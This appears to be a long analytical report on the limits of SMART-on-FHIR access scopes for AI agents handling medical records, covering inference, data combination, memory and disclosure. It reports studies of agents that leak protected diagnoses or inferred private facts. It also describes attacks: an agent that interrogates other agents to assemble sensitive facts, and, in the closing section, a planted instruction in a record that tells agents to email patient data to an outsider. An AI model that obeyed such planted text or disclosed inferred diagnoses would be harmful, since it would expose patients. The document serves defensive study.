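However, a scope releases the whole prescription, not just the drug's name. Doctors often use different doses and forms of buprenorphine for pain and for dependence, so those details could show which one the patient is being treated for. FHIR prescriptions also have a field for the reason, and if the doctor filled it in, the agent can read the diagnosis there.

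With the same illustrative numbers, the scopes in Patient 123's token make a large difference to what the agent can conclude about HIV:

| What the token covers | Relevant item | Probability of HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | None | About 0.4% |
| Vital signs and prescriptions | Antiretroviral | 55% |
| The same, if she also takes the second drug | Both drugs | 98% |
| Vital signs and laboratory results | Viral load | Practically certain |

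A narrow scope can therefore protect a diagnosis without hiding it completely. How well it does so depends on which clues remain.

### Inference from real hospital records

Real records contain many clues besides prescriptions, and some do not look medical. In *The Tao of Inference in Privacy-Protected Databases*, Bindschaedler, Grubbs and colleagues (2018) tried to recover diagnoses they had hidden in US hospital records. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, on at least a million hospital stays from 2012, then applied it to stays from a 2013 dataset of more than six million.

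The researchers were studying the theft of encrypted databases, so their software first had to decode the less protected fields, which it did almost perfectly. Like an agent with a narrow scope, it could then see some fields and had to guess the others.

In one test they hid a single diagnosis and left everything else visible. In another they hid all 262 categories of diagnosis, which left 16 fields such as age, sex, length of stay and total charges. For each condition, the classifier picked the 100 patients it was most confident about. The last two columns show how many of those picks were correct, for four of the conditions it predicted best:

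| Condition | Share of all stays | One diagnosis hidden | All diagnoses hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 14.6% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 11.8% | 97.5% | 82.4% |
| Respiratory failure (adults) | 8.1% | 96.8% | 90.7% |
| Other complications of pregnancy | 5.6% | 98.8% | 92.3% |

With one diagnosis hidden, at least 75% of the patients the classifier picked had the condition in question for 40 of the 262 conditions. With all diagnoses hidden, it reached that level for only 10. Broader categories were easier to infer, and even with all diagnoses hidden, 97% of the patients it picked as having some mental health or substance-abuse condition had one.

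One clue to substance abuse was that a patient had left hospital against medical advice. Only about 1% of all patients did this, but they made up 96% of those the classifier picked. Leaving against advice raised the probability of alcohol or substance abuse from 8.6% to 41.1%. Because so few patients leave this way, the correlation between the two fields was almost zero, and a security expert looking for strong correlations would have missed it. FHIR stores this detail in the Encounter resource, which describes a hospital visit, so a hospital could easily release it to an agent that only needed the dates of past visits.

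These percentages apply to the easiest 100 patients among millions. An agent working on Patient 123's record cannot switch to an easier patient, as a thief looking for anyone to blackmail could. Some conditions were also hard to infer for any patient. For cancers of bone and connective tissue, only about 36% of the classifier's picks were correct.

#### The DS2 prototype

Berry, Arzt and colleagues (2014) tested HIV specifically, in a companion to the paper by French and colleagues with the same main title. They built a prototype, DS2, for exchanging records between health organisations in Illinois. It used predicates and reducers, and added a safety check that compares new prescriptions with the full record.

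In one worked example, a patient has HIV, a fungal infection of the lung and a bacterial infection, and takes two HIV medicines, an antifungal, an antibiotic and Procrit. A simple reducer removes the HIV diagnosis and the two HIV medicines. But the fungal infection and the antifungal still suggest a weakened immune system, and the bacterial infection adds to the evidence. Doctors also sometimes prescribe Procrit for anaemia caused by HIV medicines. To hide the HIV, a stricter reducer might also remove the fungal infection, the antifungal and the Procrit, although none of them is specific to HIV.

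The researchers tested how well a program could use such clues by hiding the HIV diagnoses in the problem lists of 130,415 patients from one hospital. They then trained several classifiers to predict HIV from the other diagnoses, excluding patients who had no others listed. The best classifier found 15% of the patients with HIV, but only 21% of the patients it flagged had HIV. When the researchers adjusted it to find 30% of the patients with HIV, only 7% of those it flagged had the disease.

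Most of the flags were wrong, but the study's figures imply that about 0.7% of the patients had HIV, so a flagged patient in the first case was still roughly 30 times as likely to have it as an average patient.

The team then compared two reducers on the problem lists of 150 patients with HIV. One followed fixed rules based on the official list of illnesses that define AIDS, and the other combined a fixed rule with a classifier. For 78% of the patients, neither reducer removed anything except HIV itself, because the remaining diagnoses, such as depression and high cholesterol, did not strongly suggest it.

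Withholding the obvious items may therefore be enough for most patients, but these tests covered only problem lists. Medication records can contain obvious items too. If a hospital hides a patient's HIV entry but releases the antiretroviral prescription, the prescription still suggests the diagnosis.

#### Protecting the clues as well

In *Enabling Health Data Sharing with Fine-Grained Privacy*, Bonomi, Gousheh and Fan (2023) tried to protect sensitive diagnoses together with the facts that reveal them. They used MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified intensive-care records, and started with 45 diagnosis codes for drug abuse, alcohol abuse, HIV and sickle cell anaemia.

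The software first learned which codes tend to follow one another in patients' histories. It used these patterns to find the ordinary codes that revealed the most about sensitive ones, and added those ordinary codes to the protected set. It then changed protected codes at random, usually to medically similar ones, so that a reader could not rely on any of them.

To compare this method with simple deletion, the researchers measured how often a simulated attacker's guesses were correct for the most exposed code. They also calculated each patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days and counted how many of the 44 high-risk admissions still appeared high-risk in the altered data.

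| Protection | Attacker's correct guesses, most exposed code | High-risk admissions still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 100% | 10 of 44 |
| Random changes, strong setting | 43% | 7 of 44 |
| Random changes, medium setting | 43% | 11 of 44 |
| Random changes, weak setting | 63% | 33 of 44 |

Deletion did badly on both measures. It left at least one code that the attacker could always guess correctly, and it hid illnesses that the risk score depended on. The weak setting did better on both, though the attacker's figures are for the worst code, not a typical one.

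Random changes to patient records can suit research on large groups, where individual errors matter less. They would be dangerous in Patient 123's treatment because her doctor could not tell which of her diagnoses were real.

### What language models can infer

The classifiers in these studies learned from many records and could use only the fields their designers chose. A language model can connect an antiretroviral with HIV without special training, and can also read notes and messages.

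Staab and colleagues drew attention to this ability in 2023. They found that models could infer a person's profession, health status and relationships with high accuracy, even when the text contained no explicit identifiers, according to *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026). In an adapted version of their test, included in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), a model is instructed to act as an expert investigator, read one person's Reddit comments, reason step by step and make three guesses about a personal attribute. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes other studies that used language models to infer depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from what people wrote.

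#### Removing clues from text

Because scopes cannot remove a sentence from a clinic note, a hospital might have a language model edit Patient 123's note before the agent reads it. Jeon and colleagues tested how well models do this kind of editing. They collected 514 essays and emails, wrote 187 policies about what to keep secret, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts, including some that were only implied. After each model edited the texts, another model judged which facts a reader could still infer.

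Blacking out words and phrases removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model. Rewriting the texts removed more of them, but also much more harmless information. GPT-5-mini did best, removing 80.9% of the sensitive facts after two rounds of rewriting, but it kept only 37.6% of the other facts.

None of these texts were medical, and the models date from 2025. Newer models may be better at both editing text and inferring what was removed. If results for clinic notes were similar, the agent could still infer about a fifth of the sensitive facts and would lose most of the note's useful information.

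#### A test on clinical data

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) used real patient records in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on about 378,000 notes from family doctors, then gave it some facts about a patient and had it write a clinical note. Another model checked whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, depression and abortion.

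In the test most relevant to scopes, the model received a patient's name, basic facts such as age and occupation, and a list of medicines that excluded any associated with the diagnosis in question. The researchers scored how well the model's notes distinguished patients with a diagnosis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model averaged 0.59 across diagnoses and scored 0.67 for HIV. It did almost as well for patients whose notes it had never seen, so it was probably relying on general patterns rather than memory.

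This suggests that removing the most revealing drugs can hide a diagnosis quite well. But the model was far smaller than those used in leading agents, and it was asked only to continue a note. A larger model told to look for hidden conditions might be much better at inferring them.

Scopes also cannot stop a model from revealing diagnoses it memorised in training. When the researchers gave the same model the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location, its score rose to 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion. Most of that improvement came from notes it had memorised. If a hospital trained its agent's model on its own notes, the agent could disclose Patient 123's HIV diagnosis before sending any FHIR request.

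#### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how well an agent can infer withheld information under actual SMART scopes. In the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance what the program would see. But even with a narrow token, an agent can choose its searches, follow up a suspicious prescription and read any notes within its scopes.

PhysicianBench could be a starting point, because Liu and colleagues built it on an open-source FHIR server with real, de-identified records. Researchers could give the same agent tokens with broader or narrower scopes and ask about a diagnosis that each token withholds. They would need to count false alarms as well as correct guesses. Otherwise, an agent that assumed everyone on an antiretroviral had HIV would look more successful than it was.

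### Why hospitals cannot remove every clue

Clinicians make these inferences too. A pharmacist who sees Patient 123's antiretroviral will probably think of HIV, and a good one will consider that when checking her other medicines. The prescription scope does not seem to have failed just because an agent can reach the same conclusion.

Clinicians can often tell when a record has gaps. *Behavioral Health Professionals' Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 2)* (Ivanova, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports discussions with 28 staff, mostly non-prescribers, at two clinics. The staff saw a real patient's record but were not told that the patient had chosen to hide parts of it. In 26 of 32 relevant statements, they recognised that something was missing. One participant would have asked a patient with schizophrenia why the record listed no antipsychotic.

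A missing entry can therefore reveal information. If a hospital hid only the HIV entry on Patient 123's problem list, a reader who saw the antiretroviral could infer both the diagnosis and that someone had withheld it.

Participants worried most about safety. One pointed out that combining MAO inhibitors, a class of antidepressants, with a pain medicine can be fatal. Patient 123's treatment carries a similar risk, because some HIV medicines raise the level of common blood-pressure drugs in the body. She might want to hide her antiretroviral because it is an HIV medicine, but an agent reviewing her treatment needs information about it for the same reason. On a server that accepts detailed search conditions, the hospital could limit the agent to blood-pressure medicines, but the agent might then recommend a dose that is too high for her.

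Ivanova and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which 105 patients could restrict access to their records, and 45 did. The clinic's staff could override the restrictions and did so for 14% of the patients in the trial. In a survey afterwards, 63% of the 24 staff who replied strongly agreed that restricting access would probably reduce the quality of their care. The staff still agreed that patients should have this control.

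Removing more clues increases the risk. Berry and colleagues note that for a patient with many HIV-related illnesses, a reducer may have to delete so much that sending no record would be better. Chan and colleagues expect doctors who know that information is missing to ask more questions and order more tests, but patients can tolerate only a limited number.

#### Checking safety without showing the record

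The safety check in DS2 is a compromise. The doctor sees the reduced record and proposes a medicine. Separate software compares the medicine with the full record and warns the doctor of any conflict. The doctor can then ask the patient for more information or access. For Patient 123, the agent would receive only her blood-pressure prescriptions, while ordinary software checked its suggestions against all her medicines.

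However, a warning can reveal some of the hidden information. If the software reports that a common blood-pressure tablet conflicts with something hidden, the agent can infer that the patient takes one of a limited group of drugs. It could then propose other medicines and use the warnings to narrow down the group. The hospital could reduce this risk by sending the warnings to the doctor instead of the agent, or by limiting how many medicines the agent can check.

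#### Choosing scopes with inference in mind

Before granting a scope, a hospital can ask what a knowledgeable reader would conclude from the data released. It should treat `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` as permission to learn about any condition for which Patient 123 takes a distinctive drug. This may be acceptable if the agent works only for her doctor, who already knows she has HIV. But if she has asked the hospital to keep her HIV from an outside service, the hospital does not meet her request by giving that service a token that excludes her diagnoses but includes her prescriptions.

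Security labels, which are codes attached to individual resources, could let the server withhold the antiretroviral and release her other prescriptions. Someone would still have to decide which resources count as clues, and the agent might find more clues in another hospital's records.

The hospital also has to plan for wrong inferences. In the illustrative example, 45% of the patients on the antiretroviral do not have HIV. If an agent added HIV to the chart of a patient who takes the drug to prevent infection, doctors might treat the guess as a diagnosis. The hospital can prevent this by withholding permission to create Condition resources and by requiring the agent to say which of its statements come directly from the record.

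## What can an agent learn by combining records?

An agent may hold several tokens, from different organisations or for different tasks, and can combine all the data it reads through them. In the formula below, R1 to Rn are the data the agent has read with each of its n tokens. K0 is the information it had before it sent any request, including what its model learned in training.

```
K = K0 ∪ R1 ∪ R2 ∪ ... ∪ Rn
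```

The server that accepts the first token can keep R1 within that token's scopes, but it cannot limit K because it does not receive the other tokens. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives a simple example of the same problem, in which two agents are each allowed one purchase and buy two things, even if the user wanted only one.

The agent may also be able to infer a fact that no server released. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes such a fact as g(K), where K is what a reader has learned and g is the way the reader combines it. The paper calls the result compositional privacy leakage if no single source reveals the fact. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agent privacy, distinguishes this from ordinary inference, such as guessing that a patient has HIV from one prescription, because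 composition needs at least two answers.

### Several data holders for one patient

Suppose Patient 123 connects a health assistant to two organisations. Her hospital releases her prescriptions, including one for buprenorphine. A counselling centre that treats grief, anxiety and addiction releases only her appointments, which are weekly.

In the earlier illustrative example, 1% of patients were dependent on opioids, and buprenorphine was 40 times as common among them as among other patients. Suppose that weekly visits to this centre are 20 times as common among them, and that the two clues are independent:

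| What the agent has read | Probability of opioid dependence |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Appointments | 17% |
| Prescription | 29% |
| Both | 89% |

Both servers enforced their tokens correctly, and neither released a diagnosis. The hospital might have withheld the buprenorphine if it had known about the appointments, but SMART gives it no way to find out what another organisation has released. The agent does not have to work out that the two records belong to the same woman, because she connected both herself.

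### Several patients

User-level and system-level scopes let an agent combine the records of different people. Suppose Patient 123 has asked the hospital to hide her HIV status from its agent, and the hospital withholds the diagnosis, the antiretroviral, the viral load and the clinic note. Her sister sees the same doctor, and the sister's record has a FamilyMemberHistory resource (the FHIR type for relatives' illnesses) that lists a sister with HIV. If the doctor's agent holds `user/*.rs`, it can read that entry. If the sister's record also names Patient 123 as her emergency contact, the agent can work out that the entry is about Patient 123.

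Genetic results can reveal information about relatives even without such an entry. If the sister inherited a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, Patient 123 has about a one-in-two chance of having it too.

An agent with system-level scopes could find connections that no single record contains. If it can read laboratory results and addresses across the hospital, it might notice that two people in one household tested positive for the same sexually transmitted infection in the same week.

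A hospital can reduce these risks by issuing a separate patient-level token for each record. But this works only if the agent discards what it learned from one patient's record before it opens the next.

### Several sessions joined by memory

An access token may expire within an hour, but an agent's memory can last for months. Many assistants write notes about each session and retrieve them when they seem relevant to a later task.

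Combining records weakens the protection of issuing a narrow token for each task. The token for reviewing Patient 123's treatment covers her prescriptions but not her name, while the token for confirming her telephone number covers her name but not her prescriptions. If one agent does both tasks and files its notes under her patient identifier, it can connect her name with her antiretroviral prescription. Wei and Xiong point out that revoking access does not recall information a server has already released. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that fully solves the problem of deleting data from an agent's memory.

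*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tests how often agents reveal facts they have pieced together from several sessions. In one example, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and mentions the booking code in another session. Later, the user comes across a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. If the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent might mention the counselling, although the list does not require it.

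The researchers wrote 288 synthetic histories of this kind. Three language models checked that no single session revealed the sensitive fact, and at least two of the three had to work it out from the whole history. An agent running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B then did an ordinary task after being told not to volunteer private facts the task did not need. The researchers counted a disclosure if, in at least two of three attempts, the agent stated the service, place and date and linked them to the user.

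| What the agent received | Cases with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| No history | 0% |
| Notes from one of six memory systems | 5.9% to 13.9%, depending on the system |
| All earlier sessions in full | 22.9% |

The memory system with the lowest disclosure rate owed much of its advantage to omitting details, since it supplied all three in only 60% of attempts. When the model received all three, it disclosed them 11% to 14% of the time, whichever system supplied them. With these notes, the agent completed only 14% to 20% of its tasks, so a more capable model might behave quite differently.

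A stronger model does not necessarily leak less information. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a broader test of inappropriate disclosure, GPT-6 Astra running on OpenAI's Agents SDK leaked protected information in 45% of tasks on the first run, and in 54% when repeated runs were included.

Yang and colleagues also removed shared identifiers and other clues that linked them from some of the notes. This could change whether the agent stated the sensitive fact, even though the service, place and date were still visible. A hospital could try something similar by giving Patient 123 a different identifier in each task, but her name or date of birth would still let the agent join the notes.

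Memory also affects what people tell an agent. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users whose 24 personal attributes, such as age, income, disability and health insurance, came from US Census survey records. Each user had 80 sessions with a support agent. The software summarised every session in both conditions, but the agent could consult the summaries in only one. A language model then tried to infer each user's attributes from all of that user's summaries. Averaged over four support models, it inferred 59.3% correctly when the agent had used its memory and 53.3% when it had not.

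Both arrangements stored every session, so the difference came from the conversations. When the agent had access to its memory, 38% of its replies brought up a detail from an earlier session, often as an assumption. Users confirmed the detail or let it pass, and the software recorded it again. Refusing to discuss a subject did not reliably help. After a user declined to talk about health insurance, for example, the model's next guess tended to shift towards "not covered".

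Kaneko and colleagues could undo most of the harm with a short instruction telling the agent not to state, assume or ask about the user's attributes unless the user raised them. In tests with two of the models, this reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in the agent's answers.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users and concerns demographic attributes, so it does not show how often an agent would learn a diagnosis. But in a pilot with eight real people, more attributes first became inferable for every participant while the memory was on than while it was off. If Patient 123's assistant mentions her antiretroviral in passing, she may well reply with something about her HIV, which would give the agent a diagnosis that every FHIR server had withheld.

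### Several agents that exchange partial results

A hospital might divide a job among several agents so that each needs only a narrow token. Suppose one agent can read Patient 123's appointments, a second can look up where doctors work, and a third coordinates them but holds no access token. The first agent reports that the patient is seeing a certain doctor on Friday, and the second reports that this doctor works in the HIV clinic. The coordinating agent can infer that the patient probably has HIV.

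Patil and colleagues tested this kind of leakage in 119 scenarios, splitting the data among several agents so that none had enough to reach the conclusion alone. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has a list of purchases and the third has insurance claims. Their combined data shows that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

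An attacking agent, running on Qwen3-32B, questioned the other agents one at a time. The researchers compared six ways of defending against it:

- Reasoning only: the agent thinks step by step about each question, using its own data.
- Sensitive list: it also receives a list of combinations to protect.
- List and history: it also receives the earlier questions.
- Theory of mind: it also estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out.
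- Self-voting: it votes several times on whether to answer, and a single vote against is enough to block the question.
- Collaboration: the agents share their histories and vote, and any one of them can block the question.

Each cell gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the defence stopped the attacker, then the percentage of harmless scenarios that still succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
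|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Sensitive list | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| List and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaboration | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask, so better planning could add little to the leakage in these tests. An attacker that had to devise its own plan would probably succeed less often, but a stronger model than Qwen3-32B might carry out the same plan more successfully.

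Seeing the earlier questions improved GPT-5's performance considerably, made little difference to Gemini's, and did not improve Qwen's. A history is useful only if the defender can work out what the answers reveal together. Collaboration lost the least usefulness for the protection it provided, but about three in ten harmless scenarios still failed.

#### A test with emergency records

*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem using real, de-identified records from an emergency department. A small model inside the hospital managed each visit and could consult three more capable models outside it. One interpreted test results, one suggested diagnoses, and one advised whether to admit the patient. The outside models could also ask for more information.

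To measure the risk, another model extracted facts such as age, sex and symptoms from the outgoing messages. The researchers then counted how many of the database's 205,504 patients matched those facts. If M1 is the set of patients who match the messages from the first visit, and so on up to visit T, the number who match all the visits is:

```
k = |M1 ∩ M2 ∩ ... ∩ MT|
```

Another visit can reduce the number of people the patient could be, but never increase it. When the local model was Gemma 4 12B and its only privacy protection was written instructions, its messages narrowed the patient to ten or fewer people in 48% of single visits. After the researchers linked each patient's visits, the figure was 92%. A second method rewrote every message before it left the hospital. With Gemma, this lowered the figures to 1% and 8%, but with the smaller Granite 4.2 8B they were 42% and 91%.

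Under the written instructions, Gemma also sent the name of the patient's next of kin in 73% of cases. The researchers had invented these names, but in a real hospital, a recipient with access to the relative's record could use the name to find that record.

Wang and colleagues then trained the local model with a reward that reflected everything it had sent during a visit, instead of scoring each message separately. Afterwards, no patient could be narrowed down to ten or fewer people, even by combining messages across visits, and the model's average accuracy rose slightly. However, when the outside models had not requested personal information during training, the local model still disclosed some in 81% of cases where they later requested it. The re-identification test also assumes that an attacker can compare the messages with a full list of patients, which most recipients would not have.

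Agents can also exchange numerical representations instead of text. In *LatentDx* (2026), agents at different hospitals work together on rare diseases. Each keeps its records and sends only a numerical representation to the agent that makes the diagnosis. This avoids sending readable notes, but the paper still had to consider whether someone could reconstruct the text or learn that a hospital's database contained a particular case.

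### What the model learned in training

An agent may already have information about a patient before it uses any access token. The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained on family doctors' notes could recall diagnoses such as HIV when given only a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location.

Billing staff, people in the same household or anyone who sees an appointment reminder could know those five details. An agent could get most of them with the scopes `patient/Patient.rs` and `patient/Appointment.rs`, which don't cover diagnoses, prescriptions or laboratory results.

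When the model received these details, 96% of the notes it wrote copied passages from the patient's real notes, drawing on nearly three of them on average. It was right every time it attributed HIV to a patient, though almost half of the patients in that test had HIV. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, its score for HIV fell from 0.82 to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

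No access token governs this route, and revoking the agent's tokens would not remove the notes from the model.

The results may not apply to the models in commercial agents. Ronaghi and colleagues used notes that still contained names, chose patients who had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and tested the model before the training that normally turns it into an assistant. That training might make the model copy notes less often, but it might also make it more likely to answer questions about a patient. More than a third of the copied text was standard template wording, which reveals little. A hospital should still ask a supplier whether its model was trained on identifiable patient records.

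### Making access depend on what the agent has already read

One way to limit which records an agent can combine is to restrict what it may read based on what it has already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule of this kind for financial analysts. An analyst with inside information about one company must not advise its competitor.

Brewer and Nash group all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any dataset. After reading about Oil Company A, the analyst may still read about Bank A, but not about Oil Company B. An analyst who started with Oil Company B would have the opposite restriction. The system grants a request for file r only if this condition holds for every file c that the analyst has already read:

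```
class(c) ≠ class(r)  or  dataset(c) = dataset(r)
```

To apply the rule, the system keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, and marks the files each user has read.

A gateway between the agent and the two organisations could put Patient 123's buprenorphine prescription and her counselling appointments in the same class, as separate datasets. After reading the prescription, the agent could still read her blood pressure but not her appointments.

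SMART scopes cannot express this rule because they are stateless. Whether `patient/Appointment.rs` covers an appointment depends only on the scope and the launch context, not on whether the agent has already read the prescription. A hospital could build the rule into its own underlying permissions, but it would see only the requests made to its own server.

Brewer and Nash found a similar gap in the Bell-LaPadula model, a military policy that compares fixed labels on users and files. If an analyst fell ill and a colleague took over, the labels would not show whether the colleague had already read a competitor's files.

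A server or gateway that applied such a rule to agents would have to remember:

- Who has read the data. Brewer and Nash attach the history to the person, not the program, because otherwise a user could open competing datasets with two different programs. An agent's history would have to follow it, and the person it works for, from one token to the next and to any other agents it uses.
- Which resources each data holder has released to them.
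- Which combinations the rule forbids.
- Where the information went next. An analyst could copy facts about Oil Company A into Bank A's file, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore restrict writing too. For an agent, the rule would have to cover stored notes and messages to other agents.

The gateway would need to keep this history for at least as long as the agent keeps its memory. It would also need to record each request before checking the next. Otherwise, two agents working for the same person could request the prescription and the appointments at the same moment, and both requests would pass.

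Restricting writing also has a drawback. According to Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992), the original write rule lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler instead adds conflicts as information moves.

The list of forbidden combinations is harder to maintain in medicine than in finance, where it is usually clear which companies compete. Brewer and Nash do not address the problem of inference, and Yang and colleagues point out that the record that makes a note sensitive may not yet exist when the agent stores the note. The gateway's history would also be sensitive, because it would show which records an agent had opened for each patient and where that patient receives care.

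A strict wall could also harm patients. An analyst can leave the second oil company to a colleague, but Patient 123's treatment may require both records in a forbidden combination. If an agent read her appointments first, it could not see that she takes buprenorphine and might suggest a sedative that is dangerous to combine with it. A hospital might therefore prefer the gateway to ask the doctor for approval instead of refusing the request.

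Another approach lets the agent combine the data but restricts where the result can go. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that labels an agent's working memory as soon as the agent reads a protected record. From then on, the system blocks the agent from sending anything derived from that memory to any outside recipient except the person the data is about. This is a form of information-flow control, the only kind of mechanism in Lahjouji and Colaco's survey that addresses both compositional leakage and inference across sessions. It needs much less history than a Chinese Wall, because one label can replace a list of everything the agent has read. But a label this broad could also stop the agent from sending a routine referral to another clinic.

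## What governs disclosure after an agent has read a record?

A SMART scope limits what an agent may request from the FHIR server, but not what the agent does with the data it receives. Suppose a patient's employer wants proof that she attended an appointment, and her doctor asks an agent to write the letter. The agent reads her prescriptions while checking her record. If the letter mentions her antiretroviral, the employer may infer that she has HIV, even though the agent stayed within its scopes.

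### Routes out of the agent

When language models only answered questions, a developer could protect private data by filtering the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents have removed this single checkpoint, because they also pass data to tools, memory and other agents along the way. Patient 123's HIV status could leave by any of these routes:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Final answer | The letter to her employer mentions the antiretroviral. |
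| Other tools | The agent puts her name and the drug into an email or a web search. |
| Logs | The software around the agent stores every reply from the server for debugging. |
| Memory | The agent saves a note about the drug and uses it in a later task. |
| Model provider | The company that runs the model receives the text the model reads, and may keep a copy. |
| Shared records | The agent copies the drug into a comment on her next appointment, which receptionists can read. |

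Scopes partly restrict the last route. An agent without permission to change appointments cannot add the comment, but if it has that permission, the scope does not restrict what it writes.

A hospital can avoid sending records to an outside model provider by running the model on its own computers. *EHRSummarizer* (Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that summarises FHIR records with either a hosted or a local model. The program can discard the patient's data after each summary and keep only the summary, the status of each retrieval and minimal logs. A local model gives the hospital more work, such as monitoring and upgrades. The paper reports no measurements of how well this design protects privacy.

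### Access questions and use questions

In Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data*, Eugene Vestel distinguishes access questions from use questions. Whether an application may read a patient's observations is an access question, and the scope `patient/Observation.rs` expresses the answer precisely. Use questions concern what the application may do with the data after reading it, such as whether it may keep a copy after the session ends, send the data to a model provider in another country, train a model on it, or infer a diagnosis and act on it. A scope cannot express the answer to any of these.

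Vestel has an interest in this argument, having developed HealthClaw Guardrails, a free program that sits between agents and FHIR servers, and CareAgents, a consumer app that uses it. Health Samurai, which published the essay, sells a FHIR server. But the distinction does not depend on these products. Once an agent has the data, it can keep, share or train on it without sending the server another request. Some terms of a patient's consent, such as a ban on sharing data, also concern how data is used.

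### Judging a disclosure by its context

Contextual integrity offers a way to answer questions about use. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its context. Patient 123 expects her doctor to tell a pharmacist about her antiretroviral, but not to tell her employer the same fact.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes an information flow by five parameters. The table gives their values for the letter and shows which ones SMART fixes when the server sends data to the agent.

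| Parameter | The letter to the employer | What SMART fixes when the agent reads the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, on the doctor's behalf | The FHIR server that accepts the token |
| Recipient | The employer | The application that received the token |
| Subject | Patient 123 | Patient 123, if the scope is at patient level |
| Information type | Her attendance, and possibly a prescription | The resource type, and sometimes a category |
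| Transmission principle (the conditions of the transfer) | Proof of attendance only | Little beyond the token's expiry |

The scope string mainly specifies the type of information, and the launch context and token specify most of the rest. All of this applies only to the transfer from the server to the agent, so SMART specifies nothing about the letter.

Nissenbaum also asks whether the norms for a piece of data are enough for facts inferred from it. Patient 123 might let a delivery company see which tablets to bring her, but object if the company's software inferred from them that she has HIV and recorded it.

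#### Turning the theory into software

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, built a gate that decides which documents an assistant may receive. Each document is labelled with its sensitivity and the roles allowed to read it. The gate compares the label with the requester's role and, for documents about individuals, checks that the requester is assigned to that person. It does not process the wording of the request, so a persuasive request cannot change the decision.

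The researchers tested the gate with 105 synthetic documents and 24 fictional requesters, including doctors, nurses, patients and IT contractors. When a person wrote the labels, the gate followed the policy in all 2,520 decisions. They then had language models write the labels in seven configurations. The models judged a document's sensitivity correctly 78% to 86% of the time, but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80% of documents. As a result, the gate allowed 9 to 64 prohibited disclosures and refused 26 to 100 permitted ones.

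Some of these differences may be matters of opinion, because the comparison used a single annotator. But between 13 and 124 of the decisions also varied when the models labelled the same documents five times.

In a separate test, the models judged 214 flows of information from HIPAA court cases. The most accurate model judged 87.8% of them correctly, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. A hospital should therefore be wary of letting an agent decide whether an employer may receive a fact from a patient's record. Thornton and colleagues recommend that accountable people write the policy and that software outside the model enforce it.

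The gate controls only what reaches the assistant. If Patient 123's doctor may read her prescriptions, the doctor's assistant may read them too, but the gate does not check the letter the assistant writes.

### Hostile text in a record

A planted instruction, like the one that could send an agent to the record of Patient 123's sister, can also make an agent disclose data. For example, an outsider might leave a message in Patient 123's record with instructions for any agent that reads it to email the outsider a summary.

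This leak can happen only if the agent can both read untrusted text and send data out. A hospital can prevent it by removing either ability, but many useful tasks, such as answering a referral letter, need both.

Planted text can do harm without containing an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent can do what its user asked and still pay the wrong person. In a hospital, a referral letter with a false fax number could similarly lead an agent to fax records to the wrong recipient.

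In medicine, planted text can also look like an ordinary clinical statement. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests systems in which several medical agents discuss a case. All the agents read the same record, so one planted passage could move most of them to the same wrong answer. Existing defences looked for instructions and missed passages that resembled normal clinical text. A new defence compared the clinical judgements in a record with the patient's findings, then had the agents decide again without the judgements that the findings did not support. It reduced the attacks' success rate to 4–7% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The defence protects the diagnosis but does not control where the data goes.

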